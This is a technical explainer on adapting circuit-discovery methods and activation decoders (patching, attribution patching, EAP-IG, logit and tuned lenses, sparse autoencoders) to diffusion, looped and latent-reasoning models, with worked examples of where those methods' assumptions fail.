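# Adapting circuit discovery and activation decoding to models that compute by repeated refinement

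## What are the tools, and what are iterative refinement models?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining, and often altering, the numbers inside it while it runs. Researchers developed most of its tools on language models that generate text from left to right, producing each token (a word or a piece of one) in a single pass through their layers. Some of these tools find circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network (some of its components and the connections between them) that accounts for a particular behaviour. Other tools decode activations, the vectors a network computes on the way to its output, into something a person can read, such as a ranked list of words.

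An iterative refinement model produces its output by applying the same network repeatedly to a state, revising the state each time. Image generators that turn noise into a picture have worked this way for years, and more recently some language models have too. Each application of the network is called a step, and the sequence of states from the first step to the last is called a trajectory. We first explain the tools on ordinary language models, where they are easiest to understand.

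### Inside an ordinary language model

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer turns every token into a vector and then keeps one running vector per position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions: it has several heads working side by side, and each head weighs the other positions and adds a mixture of their contents. In an ordinary language model the attention is causal, so a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position by itself. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after the $\ell$-th pair, and we leave out normalisation, then

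$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any depth is therefore the input vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this additive form as central because it lets researchers split the model's computation into separate contributions. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

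### Activation patching

The standard example in this field is completing a sentence with the right name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild* and studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

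Which parts of the network do this? Activation patching answers by copying an internal activation from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a similar sentence about John and Mary at the store. The clean prompt ends with "John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary does the giving, so that the answer becomes "John". The metric $M$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites a single activation $a$ with its saved clean value, and lets the rest of the computation proceed:

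$$\text{effect}(a) = M(\text{corrupted run with } a \leftarrow a_{\text{clean}}) - M(\text{corrupted run}).$$

A large effect means that this one activation carries enough information to flip the answer. The researcher then repeats the procedure for every other activation of interest. When Nanda patched the residual stream layer by layer, patching the early layers had an effect only at the name just before "gave", the one word that differs between the two prompts. Patching the late layers had an effect only at the final word, and the switch came at layers 7 and 8. So the information about who is giving moves to the end of the sentence in those two layers. The experiment doesn't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because patching traces only the difference between its two inputs, and both prompts call for a name.

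The direction of the copy matters as well. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Suppose component C produces the answer only if A and B are both right. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, and the experiment misses A. Corrupting A in a clean run breaks the answer and finds it. If either A or B would do, the situation reverses. (Heimersheim and Nanda's names for the two directions are "denoising" and "noising", an unlucky choice for anyone who also works on diffusion models, where denoising means something else entirely.)

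Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which changes the signal along only one connection. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the duplicate, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output. They also found backup heads, which do almost nothing until the main copying heads are disabled and then do much of their copying. This redundancy makes an important component look less important than it is.

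### Attribution patching and EAP-IG

Activation patching needs a fresh forward pass for every activation it tests. GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 connections between components, and larger models have far more. Nanda's attribution patching replaces all those runs with one linear estimate:

$$\text{effect}(a) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a},$$

with the gradient taken at the corrupted run. To put invented numbers on it: suppose one entry of a head's output is 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 on the clean one, and the gradient is 0.4, so that each unit of increase raises the metric by 0.4. The estimate for that entry is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The estimate for the whole head is the sum over its entries. A single backward pass yields the gradient for every activation in the network, so two forward passes and one backward pass cover every possible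 patch. For GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, Nanda puts the saving at about 30,000-fold when the aim is to test each head at each position of a 100-token prompt.

Attribution patching assumes that the metric responds linearly to changes in activations. Nanda found this approximation decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for big ones, such as an entire residual stream. He recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking them with slower methods. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two classes of failure that make the method overlook important components.

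Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to connections instead of components and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Their version reverses the direction of Nanda's, taking the gradient at the clean run and estimating the damage from corrupting each edge. The edges whose scores are largest in magnitude form a candidate circuit. Averaged over three tasks, EAP outperformed ACDC, a slower method that tests edges one at a time with real patches, at recovering circuits that people had already worked out by hand. But Syed and colleagues found that the scores correlated only weakly with true patching effects in one small model ($R^2$ = 0.27), so the ranking can evidently be useful even when the individual scores are inaccurate.

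One cause of poor numbers has a known remedy. A gradient describes the slope at a single point, and the slope may be flat there even though a larger change would alter the output a great deal. EAP then gives an important edge a score near zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, averaged the gradient along a path between the two inputs, borrowing an older technique called integrated gradients. The result is EAP-IG, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the embedded clean and corrupted prompts, $a_u$ and $a'_u$ the outputs of component $u$ on each, $x_v$ the input to a later component $v$, and $L$ the metric with its sign flipped. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

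$$(a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)}{\partial x_v}.$$

Each term in the sum comes from running the model on a blend of the two prompts' vectors, which doesn't correspond to any real text. Five blends were enough in practice, so the method needs five gradient computations where EAP needs one. Averaging also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, as the metric. Plain EAP cannot use it because the divergence from the clean output is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its gradient and every EAP score are also zero. Averaging avoids this problem because the gradient is not zero on the blended inputs.

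To judge the resulting circuits, Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness. They ran the model on clean prompts, corrupted every edge outside the circuit, and computed

$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - b_{\text{corrupted}}}{b_{\text{clean}} - b_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where the $b$ terms are the whole model's metric on each kind of prompt. A value near 1 means that the circuit alone does about as well as the full model. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG matched or beat those from EAP, though circuits from true activation patching sometimes beat both. All of these scores subtract one run from another position by position, so the corrupted prompt has to line up with the clean one, a requirement that *Beyond Patching* (2026) spells out for EAP and EAP-IG alike.

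### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Patching locates information but doesn't put it into words. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is a simple way to do that. It takes the residual stream partway through the network and applies the model's own final step to it.

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and LayerNorm is the normalisation that precedes it. The real output comes from $h_\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add, so the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. On the IOI sentence, a researcher could apply the lens at the last position after each layer and find the first layer at which "Mary" scores higher than "John".

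It works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, two openly available language models, the lens's top token was often just the input token, in more than half of the layers. Their explanation is that the vectors drift: a network may encode the same content differently at layer 5 and at layer 25, and the output matrix fits only the last layer's format. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

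$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution, while the model stays frozen. The target is the model's output even when it is wrong, because training on correct answers would reward the lens for learning things the model has not. The correction brought the lens's predictions much closer to the final output in every model Belrose and colleagues tried, and a correction trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss of accuracy.

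However, a tuned lens is trained to predict the final answer, so it can jump ahead to that answer and hide the intermediate work. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it does this more than the plain logit lens. They also stress that both lenses are correlational. A lens can show that "Mary" is recoverable from a vector, but patching is needed to test whether any later layer uses that information.

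### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A lens can describe a vector only in terms of output tokens, but much of what a model represents, such as that a sentence is in French or that a name has appeared twice, is not a token it is about to output. Looking at single neurons does not help much either, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

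A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope that it has a meaning a person can state. Training minimises

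$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

an error for bad reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a rougher copy. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest coefficients. To name a feature, people or language models look through the inputs that activate it most strongly and try to say what they have in common. To test the name, researchers use steering: they add the feature to the activation during generation, or scale it up or down, and check whether the output changes as the name would predict.

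Such a test is necessary because a good reconstruction does not prove that the dictionary is the right one. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, so an SAE gives one workable way to decompose a vector, and there may be several others.

SAEs also leave out computation. Trained on an MLP layer's output, an SAE can list the features present there without showing how the layer produced them. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for the MLP layer that predicts the layer's output from its input:

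$$h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}).$$

The equations are nearly the same as the SAE's, except that the target is now the layer's output, so each feature links something the layer receives to something it adds to the stream. Researchers can then draw circuits whose nodes are individual features instead of whole layers. The replacement is only approximate. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer transformer with a more elaborate variant, whose features can contribute to all later layers. The modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts.

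### Four kinds of model that refine a state

An ordinary language model also runs many times, once per token, but each run adds a token and leaves the earlier ones alone. The models below work on a state between one run and the next. Their common form is

$$s_{k+1} = F_\theta(s_k, c),$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps, $c$ is whatever stays constant (usually the prompt) and $\theta$ are the weights, the same ones at every step. Drawn as a diagram, this is a loop. A researcher can remove the loop by drawing a separate copy of every component for every step, which produces the unrolled graph. The trouble for the tools starts here, since one attention head now has as many activations as there are steps. The four families differ mainly in what $s$ is.

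In image diffusion, the state is a noisy picture, or more exactly a noisy latent: a compressed grid of numbers that a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. Training mixes clean latents with random noise and teaches the network to estimate the way back. Generation starts from pure noise at time $t = 1$ and moves to $t = 0$ in small steps. In FLUX.1, a transformer that the company Black Forest Labs released in 2024, the network predicts a velocity $v_\theta$, the direction from the clean image towards the noise, and each step moves a little the other way:

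$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t \; v_\theta(x_t, t, c).$$

The text prompt enters through $c$. Only the latent $x$ carries over from one denoising step to the next. The transformer recomputes its residual stream from the new latent at each step, so any intermediate result must be stored in the latent or computed again.

Text diffusion applies the same idea to a sequence of tokens. A masked diffusion language model starts with a mask placeholder in every position and fills the positions in over several steps. Its attention runs in both directions, so a word can depend on words to its right. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position. The sampler keeps some of these predictions, typically the most confident, and leaves the other positions masked for the next step. Two examples are LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China and Ant Group,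 and Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei that began as an ordinary language model. Each step passes a partly masked sequence to the next, and the standard samplers don't change a token after writing it.

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant with two differences. DiffusionGemma refines a canvas of 256 tokens that starts out as random words instead of masks, and any token on it can still change until the canvas is finished. It also carries a second state alongside the tokens. If $\hat p$ is the table of probabilities that the network has just computed for every position, and $E$ is the table of token vectors, one step performs

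$$z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{FFW}(\hat p E), \qquad x_{\text{next}} \sim \mathrm{Step}(x, \hat p).$$

The first rule averages the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and passes the result through a small feedforward network (FFW). The next step receives these self-conditioning vectors as an extra input, so a position with two likely tokens can pass on information about both. The second rule draws the new tokens. The default sampler accepts the positions with the most certain predictions and fills the others with new random tokens. It allows up to 48 steps per canvas and uses about 12 on average. A finished canvas becomes fixed context, and the model starts on the next 256 tokens.

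Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, keep the left-to-right habit of ordinary language models and put the repetition inside each token. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it emits a token, and the state is the residual stream itself:

$$h^{(r+1)} = F_\theta(h^{(r)}, e).$$

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025, has two layers that prepare the input, a core of four layers that repeats, and two layers that turn the result into a prediction. Its stream starts as random noise, and every loop receives the embedded input $e$ again. The user can choose the number of loops when running the model. Ouro, a family of looped models that ByteDance and academic partners published later that year, runs its entire stack of layers four times and has no separate $e$, because the input is already in the stream. Both models pass the full vector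 at every position from one loop to the next, without reducing it to words or pixels.

Latent reasoning models repeat on yet another scale. Ordinary reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text and then read that text back in. Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta and their collaborators introduced in 2024, skips the writing. For a set number of turns the model takes the vector $h_t$ at the end of its last layer, which would normally produce a token, and uses it directly as the input at the next position:

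$$e_{t+1} = h_t \quad \text{in place of} \quad e_{t+1} = E[\text{token}_t].$$

Such a vector is called a latent thought. CODI, a method from 2025, passes the vector through a small learned network before feeding it back, and trains the model so that its internal state just before the answer matches the one it reaches after reasoning in words. This family fits the definition of iterative refinement less neatly than the others, because each new latent thought takes a new position and the older ones remain available to attention. The state therefore grows, whereas a diffusion model would overwrite it. But the same network still runs repeatedly on the result of its previous run, and that result need not resemble the vector of any word in the vocabulary.

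## Which assumptions of the tools fail when a network is run repeatedly?

Researchers developed patching, lenses and sparse autoencoders for models that process a prompt by running every layer once and then output probabilities for the next token. Six assumptions hold in that setting and are rarely stated. Several of them fail in an iterative refinement model, and which ones fail determines which tools are affected. Activation patching relies on the fewest of these assumptions.

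### Six assumptions and the tools that rely on them

Circuit discovery assumes that each component acts once. A circuit diagram has one node per attention head, so a label such as "copies the name to the output" fits only if the head has a single function at a single point in the computation. In a diffusion or looped model, the head runs at every step, on a different state each time. The diagram also acquires a cycle, because the last layer's output affects the first layer's input at the next step. Syed and colleagues define edge attribution patching on a directed acyclic graph, which has no such cycles.

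Causal attention, which keeps later positions from affecting earlier ones, isn't required for patching but mostly saves work. If two prompts first differ at the fifth word, the model computes exactly the same thing at the first four words in both runs, so a researcher needn't patch there. With attention in both directions, a change anywhere can reach every position after a single attention layer, so there are more places to test and the results are harder to interpret.

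The logit lens and the tuned lens need one fixed readout after the last layer. An image diffusion transformer has no vocabulary to read out into, since its last layer produces a velocity. A latent reasoning model has an output matrix but bypasses it while producing latent thoughts. Looped models differ in where the output matrix was applied during training. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) notes that Ouro's training applied it at the end of every loop, while Huginn's applied it only after the two closing layers. When Wang and Reid fitted a single lens to Ouro's final state, it returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. Lenses fitted to the end of each loop returned meaningful words from the second loop on.

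Tools trained on a sample of activations, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), transcoders and tuned lenses, need those activations to come from one stable distribution. Image diffusion breaks this assumption because the input goes from pure noise to a clean latent. *TIDE* (2025) reports that activations in diffusion transformers vary significantly across denoising steps, and it rescales and shifts them by a step-dependent amount before they enter the SAE. According to *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), some groups train a separate SAE at each step and match up the features afterwards, while others reuse a dictionary trained at one step. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for several blocks of the network and the entire trajectory. With a separate dictionary per step, feature 512 at step 3 has no particular relation to feature 512 at step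 4, so researchers have to justify any claim that features at different steps are the same.

Attribution patching, EAP and EAP-IG use gradients, so the path from the patched activation to the metric has to be differentiable. Denoising an image, looping and feeding back a latent thought all meet this requirement because they consist of smooth operations and additions, but choosing a word is a discrete step that isn't differentiable.

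Finally, every kind of patching requires the clean and corrupted runs to stay aligned. Copying an activation from layer 12, position 7, step 3 makes sense only if that location has the same role in both runs. If position 7 already holds a word in one run but is still masked in the other, the patch replaces an activation with one that doesn't correspond to it.

| Assumption | Image diffusion | Text diffusion | Looped models | Latent reasoning |
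|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each component acts once | Fails: once per denoising step | Fails: once per denoising step | Fails: once per loop, for every token | Fails: once per latent thought, each at a new position |
| Later positions cannot affect earlier ones | Fails | Fails within the text being denoised | Holds | Holds |
| One fixed readout follows the last layer | Fails: no vocabulary | Partly: every step has a readout, but the sampler discards many of its predictions | Partly: after every loop in Ouro, only at the end in Huginn | Fails until the model returns to words |
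| Activations come from one stable distribution | Fails: noise level changes | Doubtful: the share of masks changes | Doubtful: the state changes from loop to loop | Doubtful: thoughts need not resemble token vectors |
| The path from input to output is differentiable | Holds, over a long path | Fails at every token choice | Holds up to the written token | Holds up to the first written token |
| Clean and corrupted runs stay aligned | Partly: same grid and noise, but the picture's layout can change | Fails once the runs reveal different tokens | Holds with a fixed number of loops and the same starting state | Holds with a fixed number of thoughts |

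### Unrolling the loop

The cycle is the easiest problem to remove. Unrolling a network of $L$ layers that runs for $T$ steps gives a graph of $T \times L$ layer copies in which every arrow points forward, either to a later layer in the same step or to a later step. Activation patching is as well defined on this graph as in a network run once, but each patch needs a step number as well as a layer and a position. The researcher also has to decide whether to measure the metric $M$ on the network's prediction at the patched step or on the finished output many steps later, and the two can give very different results.

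Wang and Reid's adapter for looped models presents each firing of a layer as a separate layer. Ouro's 48 layers, looped four times, become 192. Huginn loops its four-layer core 16 times and has two layers on either side of it, so it becomes 2 + 64 + 2 = 68 layers. The tools need less rebuilding for latent reasoning, since each thought already has its own position. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) extends ordinary patching to latent thoughts and labels each patch by layer and position, much as for words.

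Software written for one-pass models can mishandle a looped model without raising an error. Wang and Reid found that a standard activation recorder keeps only the last loop, because each time a layer runs, its new activations overwrite the previous ones. Huginn's code can run its loops in a mode that doesn't track gradients, which makes every gradient through the loops exactly zero. Someone who missed this would conclude that nothing in the early loops matters. Huginn also draws a new random starting state on every run, so Wang and Reid had to fix the random seed before they could compare two runs.

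Repeated steps also increase the compute needed for patching. Patching one head separately at each of 64 denoising steps takes 64 runs, and a run patched at step $k$ has to repeat every step from $k$ to the end. The total is 2,080 passes through the network, for a test that takes one pass in an ordinary model. The number of connections between components grows too. Where the residual stream carries over between loops, a head in the first loop can connect directly to components in every later loop, so the number of connections grows with roughly the square of the number of loops. A network the size of GPT-2 small, looped four times, would have about half a million connections instead of 32,491. In diffusion models, everything that passes between steps has to go through the latent or the tokens, so the count grows only in proportion to the number of steps, $T$.

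Gradients avoid the repeated runs but use memory, since a backward pass through the trajectory needs the activations of every step. Gradient checkpointing, the usual way to save memory, discards activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. Wang and Reid had to leave it off because the recomputation runs the layers again, which makes the loop count wrong.

### What counts as a component?

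In the unrolled graph, one attention head with one set of weights appears as 4, 16 or 64 nodes, one per step, so "the component" could mean either the head or the head at a particular step.

Reused weights alone don't determine whether a layer does the same thing each time it runs. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studied looped transformers that walk along graphs and found that one loop could advance the predicted position by different numbers of graph steps, depending on the state that entered it. For each run of a layer in Ouro, Wang and Reid computed an average linear map from that point to the final output. Maps from two runs of the same layer were no more alike (mean cosine similarity 0.676) than maps from any two layer runs (0.711). In Huginn, they mapped each point to the end of a nearby loop instead, and maps from the same place in different loops agreed almost perfectly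 (0.9991). So a layer does much the same thing locally each time it runs, but its contribution to the final output depends on when it runs.

The choice of how many steps to edit can also change the size of an effect. *TimeROME-DLM* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026) edited the activations of LLaDA to make it forget particular facts. An edit at every denoising step lowered the log-probability of those facts by about 83 nats (natural-log units). The same edit at one step lowered it by 32, because it reached only the tokens the model wrote at that step.

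Patching a head at each step separately and adding up the effects can give the wrong total, and a toy network shows why.

### A network that squares its input

If each step squares its input, two steps turn a clean input of 2 into 4 and then 16, while a corrupted input of 1 stays at 1. The final outputs differ by 15.

If we patch the corrupted run by replacing the first step's output with its clean value, 4, the second step turns it into 16, which recovers the whole gap of 15. If we instead replace the second step's output with its clean value, 16, we again recover 15. The two effects add up to 30, twice the gap. Both measurements are correct, but their sum counts the same effect twice, because the two sites lie one after the other on the same path and everything the output depends on passes through both. Patching both steps in a single run recovers only 15. In a network of 50 such steps,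 the sum would be 50 times the gap.

Attribution patching's linear estimate fails in a different way. Over two steps the network computes $x^4$, whose gradient is $4x^3$. At the corrupted input of 1 the gradient is 4, and the inputs differ by 1, so the estimated effect is 4, while the true effect is 15. Over three steps the network computes $x^8$, and the estimate is 8, while the true effect is 255.

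In the two-step network, the estimate also depends on where the patch goes. The true effect is 15 at all three places, but the estimate is 4 at the input, 6 at the output of the first step (a difference of 3 times a gradient of 2), and exactly 15 at the output of the second. Ranking steps by attribution score would make the last step look most important, when the only difference is that less of the network comes after it.

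Averaging the gradient along the path, as integrated gradients does, corrects most of this error. The two-step gradient is 7.8 at 1.25 and 21.4 at 1.75, which average to 14.6, close to the true 15. With so few samples, their placement matters. The EAP-IG formula takes them at the far end of each interval, here 1.5 and 2, and gives 22.75. With five samples it gives 17.9. Networks that run for more steps also need more samples. For the three-step network, the gradients at 1.25 and 1.75 average about 220, while the true value is 255.

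Repeated squaring is a harsher test than a real transformer, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it. The linear estimate can also be too high. Syed and colleagues compared attribution scores with true patching effects on a small model, and the scores were about twice as large as the true effects on average. In the outliers they examined, the metric levelled off partway between the two activations.

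### Diagnosing and correcting the linear estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where this error comes from in ordinary language models. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second measures how much the slope changes along the way, and Zhang and Wang found that it accounts for most of the error.

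They also found that the curvature arises mainly in the layers after the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were hardly correlated ($r$ = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature made it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

This suggests a warning sign. Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides the missing second term by the estimate itself:

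$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}.$$

A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were off by that much. The squaring network scores 1.5 with two steps and 3.5 with three.

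The correction is to add the second term back. A technique called a Hessian-vector product computes it with one extra backward pass, without ever writing out $H$. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several pieces and correct each in turn. They scored each method by its average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five pieces | Integrated gradients, ten samples |
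|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly to run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly to run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The gains on name completion are large. On factual recall, nearly half the range is still error after the best correction. The Pythia result shows the danger of a single correction when the change is big: the quadratic term overshot and doubled the error. (The integrated gradients here run separately for each head, which costs far more than EAP-IG's one average for the whole network.)

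Better estimates of components' effects can change which ones are included in a circuit. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect on the IOI task but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score of 1.32 flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On the same task, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the compute.

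Zhang and Wang tested GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, all of which write one token at a time in a single pass. If the error comes from the network downstream of an activation, as they conclude, it could be worse in an iterative refinement model, where an activation at the first of 50 steps has 50 times as much network downstream of it. They note that curvature can multiply with depth, so they give no guarantee for a whole network. But their measurements don't show that early layers always have larger errors. The third-order effects that their correction leaves out shrank steadily from the first layer to the last in GPT-2, but stayed roughly level in Gemma-2-2B. The squaring example also suggests that one correction will recover little of the true value over many steps. It raises the two-step estimate from 4 to 10, when the true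 value is 15, and the three-step estimate from 8 to only 36, when the true value is 255.

A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), uses some real patches instead of second derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang observed that on a given prompt, the errors of many components tend to be in the same direction. They measure a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and shift all the other estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to check the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on some factual prompts reduced the error in estimated average effects on others by 75% to 79%. The models, up to Qwen3-32B, were again ordinary ones. If errors also recurred from one step to the next, a few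 exact patches at one step might correct the estimates at all the others, but neither paper tested that.

### Sampling blocks gradients

These corrections don't help where there is no gradient. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two choices that a masked diffusion model makes at each step. The model picks the most probable token for every masked position, and it picks which positions' tokens become permanent, usually those with the highest confidence (the probability of that top token).

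Both choices are discrete. A slight change to an activation usually leaves the chosen token and the ranking unchanged, so the gradient through each choice is zero. At the point where a choice flips, the output jumps and the gradient doesn't exist. A backward pass from the finished text to an activation at step 3 therefore gives no useful information, even if patching that activation would change the whole sentence.

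One way around this is to pass on a weighted blend of tokens instead of a single token. The Gumbel-softmax method does this, and *TACC* (2026) describes it as a differentiable relaxation of categorical sampling. The gradient then describes the model's behavior on blends, which a standard masked model never receives as input. DiffusionGemma is a partial exception because its self-conditioning vectors already carry a smooth signal alongside the hard tokens.

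*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) takes a more cautious approach and never differentiates through the sampler. The method compares the activations at one layer and one denoising step with and without the prompt, holding the tokens generated so far fixed. It then integrates the gradient of the log-probability of the tokens the model has written between the two sets of activations. The scores add up to the total effect of the prompt at that step, apart from a small numerical error. Repeating this over many layers and steps gives a map of when each prompt word matters. The map can't show that something computed at step 5 caused a choice at step 20, because the method analyzes each step separately and holds the text at step 20 fixed.

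### Diverging trajectories and the random seed

Activation patching can handle hard choices because it only requires running the model, but those choices can make the runs it compares diverge. Yao and colleagues ran LLaDA three times for each fact: once normally, once with noise added to the words naming the subject, and once with that noise but with clean activations restored at one layer and step. The model kept choosing its own tokens in every run, so the runs diverged.

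A patch with a very small effect can change the order in which tokens are revealed. Suppose the sampler reveals the single most confident token at each step, and in the corrupted run position 4 has a confidence of 0.60 and position 9 has 0.58. A patch that raises position 9 to 0.61 changes which token is revealed first, and the patched run then fills in the remaining positions based on a different word. By the end the two texts may share little, and the difference between them combines the patched activation's own contribution with everything that followed from the change of order.

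Two runs would differ even without a patch, because many samplers draw tokens at random and image models start from random noise. The standard remedy is to give both runs the same random seed, the number that determines all the random draws. For images, this means both runs start from the same noise. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) produces counterfactual pictures this way. It recovers the noise that corresponds to an existing image, changes one attribute such as sex, and denoises again from the same noise.

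For text, the randomness can be made explicit. Drawing a token at random from the model's probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise $g_v$ from a Gumbel distribution to each logit $\ell_v$ and taking the largest sum:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + g_v).$$

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) records these noise values during one run of an ordinary language model, then replays them in a second run with a different prompt. A token then changes only if the new logits change which token has the largest sum of logit and noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) also uses shared noise, but to compare two different models. In a diffusion model, storing the noise for each position and step is safer than relying on the seed alone. If the patched run reveals its tokens in a different order, it may also draw random numbers in a different order, so the noise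 would no longer match the original run.

Matching the noise removes accidental differences, but two runs can still diverge, as in the example with positions 4 and 9, where the sampler used no randomness. To keep the runs aligned, a researcher also has to fix the text. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) gives the clean and corrupted examples the same target positions, masks and denoising schedule, and lets them differ only in the visible words that determine the answer. Patching then measures only what an activation does to the prediction within one step, whereas patching with the text free to change measures everything the activation leads to, including changes in the order in which positions are filled that may have little to do with the activation's content.

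### Doesn't ordinary generation repeat a network too?

A sceptic could say that little of this is new. An ordinary language model that writes 500 tokens runs its network 500 times, selecting a single token after each run and feeding it back in. Patching never strictly required causal attention either, since its formula doesn't depend on it.

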